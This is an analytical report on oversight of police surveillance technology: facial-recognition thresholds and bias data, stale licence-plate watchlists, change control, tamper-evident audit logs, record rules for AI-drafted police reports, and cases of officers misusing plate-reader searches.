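Under the older counting method, searches fell by 94% between 2021 and 2022. Much of that drop reflects about 1.9 million searches in 2021 for possible victims of a single foreign hacking campaign. Excluding those, searches fell from about 1.5 million to 204,000, or 86%. The new default also took effect halfway through the 2021 count, so the 2021 figure includes several months under the new default, which would make its true effect larger.

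The FBI introduced training and approvals at around the same time, and no comparable agency kept the old default, so we can't tell how much of the 86% drop came from the default alone. The drop also doesn't prove that improper searches fell. Some staff may have given up useful searches because getting approval was a nuisance, and others may have found the same information another way. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2025 that a filtering function in an FBI system had let staff pick out particular people's communications without recording a search. The department's lawyers concluded that these were searches too, so the published total for 2024 may be too low. A police department could make the same mistake if it counts only what officers enter in its search box.

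## Controlling thresholds, watchlists and model updates

Access control limits who can search a system, but it doesn't keep the system the same between searches. A detective with a valid login and a real case might run a photograph through facial recognition on Monday and get no match, then run the same photograph on Friday and get a name. In between, somebody may have added people to the watchlist or lowered the match threshold, the similarity score above which the system reports two images as the same person. The vendor may also have updated the model that calculates the scores. An auditor can explain the different results only if the audit log records the settings and model version for each search.

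| Setting | Who can usually change it | Who should approve a change | What test must come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match threshold | The agency's administrator, or a national police body for a shared system | A named senior officer to raise it; a body outside the police to lower it | Run the same labelled images at both thresholds and compare errors for each group of people |
| Watchlist | Any agency with the right to add entries | A supervisor who did not ask for the entry; the agency's head for a new category of people | Check that entries are current and lawful, and work out the false alerts expected at the new size |
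| Model version | The vendor, often remotely | The agency's head, after an independent test | Run the old and new versions on the same local images, then choose the threshold afresh |

Lowering a threshold needs outside approval because detectives who want more leads will ask for a lower one, and the people the system will wrongly match have no say.

### Error rates on a busy street

The true-positive rate is the share of people on the watchlist whom the system correctly flags when they pass the camera. The false-positive rate is the share of people not on the watchlist whom it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

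Suppose 50,000 people walk past a police camera in a day, 10 of them are wanted, and the system detects 9 of those 10. If it also raises one false alert per 6,000 faces, officers get 9 true alerts and about 8 false ones, so an alert is right about half the time. At one false alert per 1,000 faces, they get about 50 false alerts, and only about 15% of all alerts are right. Officers who stopped everyone the system flagged would then stop more than five innocent people for each wanted one.

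The workload changes too. Over an eight-hour deployment, 17 alerts means one about every 28 minutes, and 59 means one about every eight. If each takes ten minutes to resolve, one team can't keep up with 59. Its officers may ignore alerts, including true ones, or stop people without properly comparing the two photographs.

Ten wanted people in 50,000 is a realistic figure. Police in Southampton scanned 61,394 faces in four operations and confirmed 20 alerts, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

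The error rates are also realistic. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used footage of 401 volunteers who had walked past cameras about ten times each during five real deployments in London and Cardiff. At a threshold of 55, with 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the software would detect 89% of listed people and raise one false alert per 5,700 faces. At 45, it would detect 94% but raise one false alert per 830 faces. For the 50,000 passers-by, the lower threshold would find on average less than half an extra wanted person and add about 51 false alerts, or more than 100 false alerts for each extra wanted person found.

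False alerts also rise in proportion to the size of the watchlist, because the software compares each passer-by with more strangers. At a threshold of 55, a list of 1,800 faces would produce about one false alert among the 50,000 people, a list of 18,000 about nine, and a list of 180,000 almost 90. A force that adds minor offenders to its list therefore makes officers more likely to stop innocent people, even if the threshold stays the same. These rates are rough, because the laboratory ran its test with 180,000 faces and scaled the results down for smaller lists, and at 55 it saw only seven false alerts, all from three volunteers.

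The Metropolitan Police have done much better than the example. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were true and that its false-positive rate was about one in 330,000 faces (0.0003%). The figures don't show how many wanted people walked past undetected.

Guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests a false-positive rate below one in 1,000 in most situations. Biometric Update's *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* reports that Home Office guidance for immigration officers uses the same figure. The Metropolitan Police's false-alert rate could rise 300-fold and still meet that standard. A regulator would do better to set the limit near the rate that forces already achieve.

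Even a small change to the threshold can matter. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested NEC's NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police often use at a threshold of 0.6. Computer Weekly quotes the study's finding that at 0.58 and 0.56 false positives increased and fell disproportionately on Black people. In 2024 the MP Dawn Butler pointed out that police can lower the threshold without asking a judge, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

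### The Police National Database

British detectives also search for faces after a crime by comparing an image, such as a still from a shop camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the search tool reports about 25,000 searches a month. Trained operators review the candidates that the software finds in the database, so an error puts only people whose photographs are already there at risk.

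*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the software behind these searches, version 5.5 of a product from the German company Cognitec. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photographs were among about 180,000 reference images, and 3,914 for volunteers whose photographs were not. In the second set, any candidate above the threshold was a false positive.

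| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

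At 0.80, the rate for Black men was 0.4%, so the gap between Black and White people at that setting came almost entirely from Black women. Press reports said the software wrongly matched Black women almost 100 times as often as White women, based on rates of 9.9% and 0.1%. The rate was clearly higher for Black women, but the ratio is imprecise because the standard error of the figure for White women is as large as the figure itself, which suggests that it came from a single volunteer.

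At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives, but it missed 13% of the Black people, 9% of the White people and 2% of the Asian people who were in the database. Missed matches can leave crimes unsolved, and false matches can lead police to the wrong person.

The mix of people police search for also affects who gets wrongly matched. The National Physical Laboratory reweighted its results at a threshold of 0.70 to reflect the ethnicity and sex of people arrested in England and Wales. Asian men made up 7% of those arrests but 27% of the false top candidates, and Black women 1% of arrests but 9% of those candidates. White men were still the largest group of false candidates, at 29%, because they made up 69% of arrests.

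Real searches probably produce more errors than the test did. The test photographs were mostly sharp and well lit, and the real database is about 100 times larger than the test set.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey describe what happened next in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the country's forces. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed its decision.

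Accounts differ slightly on the timing: Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the month after the order. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a 2026 report by the police inspectorate, says the NPCC told chief constables of the increase in November 2024 and lowered the setting again later that month. Both could be right if the NPCC made its first decision in October. They agree that the NPCC made both changes, not the Home Office or the vendor.

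The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use. But the Home Office said that, at the police's setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. The laboratory's table suggests that this setting is a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, the software wrongly matched Black women in roughly one search in ten or more.

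At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have meant about 10,500 fewer searches returning a candidate to pursue. Some of those candidates were surely right. The inspectorate found that successful matches fell along with false ones, and blurry camera stills tend to score lower than the laboratory's photographs. But nobody has published how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person, and without that number the NPCC could not know how much harm either decision would do.

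The NPCC also represents the forces that wanted the leads back, so its approval was a weak check. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, could have provided a stronger check, but it didn't know. Its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

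### What police and the Home Office did in 2026

The Home Office bought a replacement from the French company Idemia. The laboratory found that this software could run accurately at settings with no significant difference between groups. The Home Office planned to test it in operation in early 2026, but in November was still promising to make it available to police the following year, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Keeping an old model is also a decision. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec had reached version 5.9 while the police database still ran 5.5. The company says the upgrades greatly reduced bias, and the police could have tested that claim while they waited for Idemia.

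A better model won't settle who controls the threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the initial settings will follow the evidence, but policing can consider later changes "as a matter of operational policy". The NPCC could therefore repeat what it did in 2024, unless the planned regulator has a say in those changes.

In the meantime, the Home Office relies on people to catch the software's mistakes. The inspectorate found that investigators didn't always corroborate a possible match before acting on it, according to Biometric Update, and that about a third of officers either wrongly thought a match counts as evidence of identity or were unsure. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, after a search linked him to a burglary in Milton Keynes, and held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said its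 officers had compared the images themselves, but told him in writing that bias in the technology may have contributed. The inspectorate could not establish whether the database's bias had caused any wrongful arrest.

Inspectors also found custody photographs that police should have deleted but could still search, and these can produce false matches at any threshold. Merseyside Police held off using facial recognition because about 300,000 photographs were overdue for deletion, Biometric Update reports.

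Essex Police paused live facial recognition in March 2026 after academics found the system significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnic groups (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). Within days, the force was preparing to resume with revised policies and a software update, according to Big Brother Watch's note on BBC coverage (*BBC*, 2026). Because the force changed both at once, it will be hard to tell which made any difference.

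Big Brother Watch had also noticed that Essex took its threshold, "0.6 or above", from the laboratory's test of NEC's software, although the force used Corsight's (Biometric Update, *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*). The laboratory warns against comparing scores from different companies' models, because the same number can mean different things, just as 30 degrees Celsius is a different temperature from 30 Fahrenheit. Its later test of Corsight's software found no significant bias at a threshold of 60, which may be equivalent to 0.6, but Essex didn't have that result when it chose the threshold.

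### Stale records in Los Angeles

Licence-plate readers can flag the wrong car even when they read the plate correctly. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General examined alerts from August and September 2025. In 161 of them, officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly, but later investigation showed the car was not stolen. Alerts led to the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles over the same two months, so there was roughly one such mistaken alert for every two vehicles recovered.

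404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* treated the 161 as traffic stops, but the inspector general didn't say that officers stopped every one of those cars. A stop after an alert can be frightening. Of the 68 stops that ended in arrests, 46 used "high-risk" tactics, in which officers typically call for backup, draw their weapons and order people out of the car.

The true number of mistaken alerts may be higher. The city uses systems from three vendors, but the inspector general could get outcomes only for Axon's cameras inside police cars. The application that shows alerts from Motorola's roof-mounted cameras doesn't record what officers did next. Axon's records are also poor, because its software enters "no action taken" whenever an officer selects nothing. It would be misleading to divide the 161 by the department's 210 million plate reads in those months, because the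 161 covers only Axon's cameras and the reads came from all the department's cameras.

A correct reading becomes a false alert when nobody has updated the record behind it. Suppose a woman reports her car stolen, finds it two streets away and drives it to work. If the police haven't removed her plate from the watchlist, the next camera will correctly report a match with an incorrect entry. Los Angeles checks plates against three watchlists:

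- The California Department of Justice's list holds entries from police across the state. An entry stays until the agency that made it removes it.
- The Los Angeles County Sheriff's list has no automatic expiry date, and only the sheriff's department manages its entries.
- The city police department's own list deletes manual entries after three days.

The police told the commission that the errors generally happened because other agencies or owners were slow to clear a plate. That is plausible, but the inspector general didn't break down the 161 by who had made the entry. The department's round-the-clock unit can remove the department's own stolen-car entries from the state's list, but not another agency's.

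The agency that lists a stolen car's plate is best placed to correct the entry once the owner or another force reports the car found. The state could require each agency to reconfirm its entries every 30 days, and delete any that aren't reconfirmed. A three-day limit on every entry would clear stale records faster, but cameras would then stop flagging cars that are still missing after three days. A vendor can update its copy of the list more often, but it cannot know whether a car is still stolen, so switching vendors from Flock to Axon won't fix a stale entry.

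The officer has the last chance to catch the error. Department policy requires officers to try to verify an alert before a stop, and they have to look up the reason for the alert separately on the car's computer. But that check fails if the computer shows the same stale record. When nobody is in immediate danger, calling the agency that made the entry would be a better check. A call might have helped Joel Feder, the journalist in the borrowed Range Rover. 404 Media reports that officers in Minnesota acted on a California police department's entry listing the plate as stolen.

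### A procedure for changing the system

Engineers use "change control" to mean that nobody alters a working system without a test, an approval and a way back. The College of Policing's *Selecting and working with suppliers* (2025) advises forces to ask vendors how they handle changes and versions. An agency should go further and set its own procedure:

1. Fix the version. The agency records the model version, the threshold and the sources of the watchlist, and extends the contract's consent clause for updates to all three. The clause's exception for security fixes should cover only those that leave the matching unchanged.
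2. Test on local data. The agency runs the old and new versions on the same images, taken with its own cameras in its own light. Volunteers are the best subjects, since police should not keep passers-by's faces for testing.
3. Get sign-off. A named official approves the change with the test results attached, including the expected numbers of false alerts and missed suspects. If the change will produce more matches, an outside body must approve it too.
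4. Tell operators before the change takes effect. Officers need to know what changed and how often an alert is likely to be right. The regulator should get the same notice.
5. Prepare the rollback. The agency keeps the old version ready to run and decides in advance what result will bring it back.

The second step needs a larger test than many agencies would expect. If a system raises no false alerts in a test, its true false alert rate is probably below three divided by the number of people tested, by a common statistical rule. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 6,000, an agency would need about 18,000 faces without a false alert, and as many again for each ethnic group it wants to check separately. Repeated walks by the same volunteer count for less, because one person's resemblance to somebody on the watchlist can cause several alerts. Few police forces can recruit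 that many people, but they can test against a much larger watchlist, as the laboratory did, so that errors become common enough to count, and then scale the rate down. National bodies should run these large tests, and local forces can add a smaller one to catch problems with their own cameras.

For the last step, the agency can calculate a trigger from the expected rate. A system that raises one false alert per 6,000 faces should average about 8 in a day with 50,000 passers-by. Chance alone would produce 15 or more on about one such day in 40, so 15 is a reasonable point at which to switch back and investigate. The agency also has to keep the old model's face templates, the numerical descriptions it compares, because a new model usually can't use them and remaking millions of them takes time.

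Switching back doesn't correct matches that officers have already acted on. The agency should list every search and alert from the withdrawn version, and have an examiner who didn't work on the case recheck each one that led to a stop or an arrest.

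## Keeping records of use that can be trusted

An agency that withdraws a faulty face-matching model can recheck the model's matches only if someone recorded which searches used it. Supervisors need the same record to check whether an officer looked up his former wife, and defence lawyers need it to find out why police stopped a client. Many audit logs contain too little detail for any of these uses.

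### What one entry has to contain

A log needs about a dozen fields to establish who did what, for whom and why. The two invented entries below record the same face search.

| Field | Useful entry | Useless entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2026, 21:06 | 14 March 2026 |
| User | Det. R. Amsel, ID 4471 | "detectives" (shared login) |
| Agency | Millbrook Police, robbery unit | Millbrook Police |
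| Requested by | Sgt T. Okoye, Harlan County Sheriff | blank |
| Query | Still from shop camera, file 88213 | "image" |
| Reason | Identify man in grey coat who robbed 12 Canal Street | "investigation" |
| Case number | 26-01877, open, assigned to Amsel | "123" |
| Sources reached | County custody photographs, 212,000 images | "all" |
| Results | 3 candidates, top score 0.87 | not recorded |
| Model version | 4.2 | "current" |
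| Threshold | 0.85 | "default" |
| Decision | Examiner rejected all 3; no stop or arrest | "no action taken" (filled in automatically) |

The useless entry has something in almost every field, so a supervisor who checked only for blanks would probably pass it.

Software can fill in eight of the twelve fields. The officer has to supply the other four, which are the requester, the reason, the case number and the decision, and can lie about any of them. The form should still require him to say whether he is searching on someone else's behalf. If he answers "no" while running a plate for a federal agent, his chief can punish the lie, whereas leaving an optional box blank may break no rule. The decision usually comes hours or days after the search, so the system should add it as a second, linked entry and leave the first unchanged.

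Dayton's police could not tell whether an officer had found anything, because Flock's logs omitted results. But a log that kept the place and time of every sighting would preserve the location data that a seven-day deletion rule is supposed to destroy. The log can instead keep the number of sightings and a reference number for each. Once the city deletes the sightings, the reference numbers no longer link to any data, but an investigator can still tell whether the officer found anything.

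### Complete, unaltered and readable by someone else

A complete log covers every use of the system and is kept for as long as anyone may need it. A log fails if staff can search without leaving an entry, as they could with the FBI's filtering function, or if officers can enter just "investigation" as the reason. A better form requires officers to state what they expect the search to establish, because a false answer then has to fit the case file.

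Even a log with good entries can be deleted too soon. Columbus could count suspicious searches back to November 2023 because it still had the records, most of which a six-month limit would have erased. Cities that delete plate scans after a few days to protect drivers should keep the search log much longer, at least until the deadlines for contesting a case or disciplining an officer have passed.

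A log can't be trusted to contain what the system first wrote if an administrator can edit entries, including those for his own searches, without being detected.

Finally, someone other than the user must be able to read the log. If a vendor holds the only record of what its own employees viewed, it can decide what an investigator sees. A police department has the same power over its own log. Five Washington cities used that power when they refused to release records of outside searches. The simplest remedy is to automatically send a copy of the log to an inspector or city auditor who doesn't answer to the police chief or the vendor.

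### The European minimum

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For remote biometric identification, the log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database the system checked, any input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

The Act's list leaves out the reason for the search, the case number, the threshold and the person who asked for the search. It also requires the input to be recorded only when there was a match, so an officer could run a neighbour's photograph and find nothing without leaving a record of the face. To detect such a search, a force has to ask the developer for more detailed records than the Act requires.

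Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the operator to do the same. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months is short for criminal justice, where a defendant may first challenge a match at a trial a year after his arrest. Each party's duty covers only the logs it controls. If the vendor hosts the system, a police force may control very few, so it should use its contract to get copies. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, these start in December 2027.

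### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Article 12 doesn't require later changes to a log to be detectable, but a fairly simple method can make them so. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, changing one letter gives a completely different code, and in practice nobody can find two different texts with the same code.

In a hash chain, the system calculates each entry's code from the entry itself and the code before it:

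h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the code of entry number i. Suppose an administrator changes the plate number in entry 500 of 1,000. Anyone who recalculates the chain will get a code for entry 500 that differs from the stored one, which shows where the tampering began. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a small open-source program that works this way. It logs the training, approval and use of language models, and a checking function reports the first entry that doesn't fit the chain.

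When one party alone holds the chain, replaying it cannot confirm that the log is unaltered and complete, so Ojewale and colleagues go too far in writing that it does. The administrator could change entry 500 and recalculate every later code, or delete the last 50 entries, and the chain would still look perfect. To prevent this, somebody else must hold a recent code. The paper makes outside timestamping optional, but a police log should always have it. If the department sends its latest code to the city auditor every night, an administrator can secretly rewrite only the entries made since the last code was sent.

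A chain is slow to check, because an auditor who wants to verify one entry may have to recalculate thousands of others. A Merkle tree avoids this. The system hashes each entry, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one code, the root, remains. To verify an entry, a checker needs only the neighbouring code at each level. The 120 or so agencies in USA TODAY's count make about 6 million searches in 100 days. A tree with that many entries has 23 levels, because each level halves the number of codes (2²³ is about 8.4 million). The checker therefore needs about 23 codes, which take up 736 bytes at 32 bytes each.

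A defence lawyer could therefore receive one entry and 23 codes, and check them against a root that the department published on the night of the search. She would see nothing of the other 6 million searches. The system should add a random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, somebody could uncover other entries by hashing every possible combination of plate number and search reason until one matched a code.

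Both methods prove that nobody changed an entry after an outsider received the code, but not that the entry was true or that every search was logged. If an officer types "robbery" while looking for his former wife, the chain preserves that false reason, though he can't replace it with a better one once questions start. The search system can help ensure that searches are logged by withholding results until it has written the entry.

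### Proving compliance in secret cases

Suspects may also learn that they are being investigated if outsiders can read the log. American courts face this problem when they order technology companies to hand over users' data, so they often seal the order and forbid the company to mention it. Google alone received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement in 2016, covering 57,392 accounts. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget to unseal many orders, and proposed a public cover sheet for each order.

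Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a stronger version of his idea. For individual orders, it relies mainly on two cryptographic tools. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it reveals nothing about a document, but its creator can later open it to show that the document is the original. A zero-knowledge argument convinces an outsider that a statement about hidden documents is true without revealing anything else about them. The participants post both to a public ledger from which nobody can delete anything:

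1. The judge signs an order and posts a commitment to it, with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The police agency sends its request to the company. It posts a commitment to the request and an argument that the request matches a judge's order.
3. The company hands over the data, then posts a commitment to its response and an argument that it supplied only what the order covered.
4. When the seal expires, the judge opens the first commitment, and anyone can check that the order is the one she issued.

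The public can see when an argument fails or a seal has passed its end date, but not whose email the police read. Another technique, secure multiparty computation, produces national totals without any court revealing its own figures. Each judge splits her number into 12 shares that mean nothing separately and sends one to each federal circuit court. The 12 courts then calculate the total together, and her number stays secret unless all 12 servers are compromised. Frankle and colleagues built working versions of the main parts and report that these can handle the roughly 900 federal judges.

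In one example, a Brooklyn prosecutor forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. A forged order would have had no matching commitment from a judge, so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid argument for it.

Someone spying for private reasons could also post nothing to the ledger. Frankle and colleagues concede that no technology can make a log match real events. They expect companies to report a police agency that fails to post, and the agency to report a company that fails to. If the two collude, their proposal relies on the trial judge to ask for the ledger entries when prosecutors present the data as evidence. That check won't stop someone spying for private reasons, because he never takes the data to court.

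American police usually search plate-reader data without a judge's order, so there is usually no order to check a search against. A city could use its case files instead. The case system would post a cryptographic commitment whenever police opened a case, and each search would have to include a proof that it referred to one of those cases. Residents could then verify that every logged search cited a real case, but not that the plate was relevant to it. Most cities would do better to start with an inspector who can read the whole log, which is cheaper, and use the cryptography where there is no inspector whom both the police and the public trust.

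### What Draft One kept

AI-written police reports need a record that shows readers which words came from the software. Axon's Draft One writes a narrative from body-camera audio and leaves gaps for the officer to fill. The officer edits the text, signs a statement that he has reviewed it, and usually copies it into the department's records system.

Errors in AI-written police reports can be serious. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a test on a past case in Australia. The software wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, although she had said on the recording that there were no threats. The officer caught the mistake. If he had missed it, the signed report alone would not have shown whether the error came from him or the software.

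The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, studied Axon's manuals and records from police departments. EFF (2025) found that Axon's report-writing software, Draft One, did not save its original draft, which disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager had told police that this was "by design", to avoid "disclosure headaches" for departments and prosecutors.

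Draft One logged when an officer requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings, but a department could not export a list of everyone who used it or of every report written with it. Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it couldn't identify such reports. The Palm Beach County sheriff's office found more than 3,000 from about four months, because its reports carried a disclosure line and staff could search for the words "Draft One". When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find their AI-written reports, an Axon representative replied that the company tracked them internally and exported the data.

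EFF overstated the case a little when it concluded that there was no meaningful way to audit the product. Palm Beach could count its reports, and a reviewer could compare any of them with the recording. But that comparison shows only that a sentence is wrong, not who wrote it. Running the audio through the software again may not help, because the new draft may differ from the lost one.

In Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon responds that Draft One copies the existing process, in which police keep only the final, approved report, and that officers remain fully responsible for every word. The comparison with ordinary drafts is weak because those record how a witness first phrased his account, whereas Draft One's text comes from software that didn't witness the events. Axon is right that the officer who signs is responsible, but supervisors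 still need the AI draft to check whether officers are correcting errors or just signing.

### California's first-draft rule

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. When police use AI to write a report, the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 524* requires the report to disclose this and name the program, and the officer to sign that the facts are verified. The agency must keep the first draft as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail identifying the person who used the AI and any footage used for the report.

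The original, stricter version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025) would have required the drafting program to maintain the audit trail, which would have pressured vendors to change their products. The final law puts that duty on police agencies. The original bill would also have made agencies keep every AI-generated draft. The president of PORAC, a police association, told KVPR (2025) that this would have significantly burdened short-staffed forces and created broad liability.

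The law requires the agency to keep only the first draft. Suppose an officer dislikes that draft, generates another and edits the second one. Anyone who compares the first draft with the signed report will mistake the software's new sentences for the officer's own words. The law also doesn't require the audit trail to include the model version. A careful department would keep every draft the software produces, with its time and model version, since drafts are just text and take little storage.

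After the law passed, EFF said departments that use Draft One could get Axon to change it, have officers save the drafts themselves, or stop using it. The second option is the weakest, because it relies on the person whose edits the draft would reveal. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* policy repeats the duty to keep the first draft, but that doesn't ensure the draft is saved. Axon revised its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) in March and again in May, so EFF's description from July 2025 may be out of date. A California police chief can check in ten minutes whether first drafts are kept by generating a draft from a test recording, editing it, closing the window and asking the records clerk for the original.

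Courts elsewhere have begun to penalise missing information about AI use. In November 2026, Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, considered an arrest report from Gilbert police that carried the Draft One disclosure. The disclosure showed that AI had been used, but Fenzel had little information about how much it had contributed. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that he therefore gave the evidence limited weight, though he found probable cause for misdemeanours. In another case he released a drink-driving suspect because the officer's original account was missing and he couldn't tell how much of the report a different program, Truleo, had written.

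Phoenix, in the same county, is testing Draft One until 31 December 2026. According to ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026), the software plants an error in every draft, which the officer must find before signing. This should discourage officers from signing drafts they haven't read, but an officer can learn to look for the planted error and skim the rest. Fenzel would not be able to tell from the error or the signature who wrote a particular sentence.

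### When officers work to the log

More record-keeping can also change the work in ways that make the records less reliable. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) builds on Philip Agre's 1993 argument that organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. Once organisations use a log to define proper conduct, people start to act with the log in mind. One of the paper's examples is "coffee badging", in which employees who must attend the office tap in at the door and soon leave. Amazon responded by requiring a minimum stay, which meant recording when people left as well.

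The paper surveyed 100 people who worked with algorithmic systems in 21 countries. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the change positive. Twenty-two said employees had changed their behaviour, often by taking more care. But 23 said employees had resisted or evaded the records. One described colleagues who altered data in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit.

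The survey supports designing better logs more than keeping fewer of them, since most respondents who noticed a change liked it. It is limited as evidence about police because the respondents came from an online recruitment platform, most had no more than five years' experience, and they worked in fields such as commerce and finance. The figure for evasion may also be too low, because people who evade records successfully don't get noticed.

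A hash chain would have exposed the bulk changes, because both the alteration and the reversal would have left entries. It can't expose work done outside the system. A strict case-number rule may lead an officer to attach a personal search to a large murder inquiry, where one more plate search looks normal. A rule about AI drafts may push officers towards tools that keep no police record at all. In litigation over immigration raids in Chicago, evidence emerged that at least one federal agent had used ChatGPT to prepare a use-of-force report, according to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026). SB 524 covers software that works from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it may not cover typed notes pasted into a chatbot.

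Departments can reduce the temptation by letting software fill in every field it can. They should also be careful about using the log to rate employees, a common practice. Of the 100 respondents, 47 said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. Officers will run more searches if they think a high count looks like hard work, and will ask colleagues to run some for them if they think it looks suspicious.

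## Detecting misuse while the system is running

A tamper-proof log won't stop misuse unless somebody reads it in time. The police chief of Braselton, Georgia, looked up the license plates of his former girlfriend, Marci Bakely, and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times. Flock's system logged the searches over about 13 months, many of them between midnight and 4 a.m. Bakely found out because he admitted in a text message to using a "Flock camera". She later looked up her plate on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects police search logs released under public-records laws. State agents arrested the chief in November 2025, 16 months after the text, and he died before a trial.

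### What the counts show

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. Forty-six of the cases involved Flock. In 26 of the 50, investigators or prosecutors said the officer had spied on a partner, a former partner, that person's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet. The Post analysed police and court records and interviewed seven alleged victims. Local news outlets had already reported many of the cases. About a week later, the Post had confirmed more than a dozen additional cases, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026).

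The Institute for Justice, a civil-liberties law firm that is suing two cities over automated licence-plate readers (ALPRs), supplied some of the Post's cases. By April 2026, its review of media reports had found at least 14 stalking cases, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*. In *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), the institute now claims "well over 100" incidents, and its list has shown 197 entries, often with a separate entry for each officer. Not every entry involves a dishonest officer, because the list also includes wrongful stops, a city that shared data with hundreds of unauthorised agencies, and a camera in Utah whose owner nobody could identify.

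Neither count gives a rate of misuse. The 46 officers are only those who were caught, in different years, while the 140,000 active users Flock reports are its users at one moment. The 46 would be about one in 3,000 of those users, and one of the company's investors called the number of cases "infinitesimally small", but estimating a rate would require checking a random sample of searches against case files.

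The number of known misuse cases rises when agencies start looking for them. WSB-TV's *2 former officers arrested, accused of misusing Flock cameras* (2026) reported that at least 40 officers had been arrested or investigated in Georgia by 16 November 2026. Georgia has made plate-reader misuse a crime, and many of its agencies had recently audited their searches. In Idaho, a sheriff searched for his wife's car several times a day, but the attorney general said he couldn't prosecute because misuse is not a separate offence there. Georgia's high count may reflect its law and its audits more than the conduct of its officers.

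Many cases came to light by luck. In Indianapolis, one officer reported himself. An audit followed, and prosecutors charged five officers over thousands of alleged improper searches, according to Indiana Public Media's *Five Indianapolis police officers charged for misusing Flock cameras* (2026). A sheriff's office in Louisiana fired a deputy after a reporter's inquiry. The office found that he had searched for his former fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years. In Milwaukee, a victim discovered an officer's searches by checking her plate on Have I Been Flocked.

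### Who can watch, and what each can see

| Who watches | What they can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's supervisor | The officer's shifts and cases, and his searches if the department gives her access to the log | Searches by officers in other units |
| The agency's administrator | Every search by the department's users, and outsiders' searches of its cameras | Whether an outsider's case is real |
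| The vendor | Every search on its own network, across all agencies | Duty rosters, case files and private relationships |
| The developer of a general AI model | Text and images that reach its servers | Which officer sent them, and what he did with the answer |

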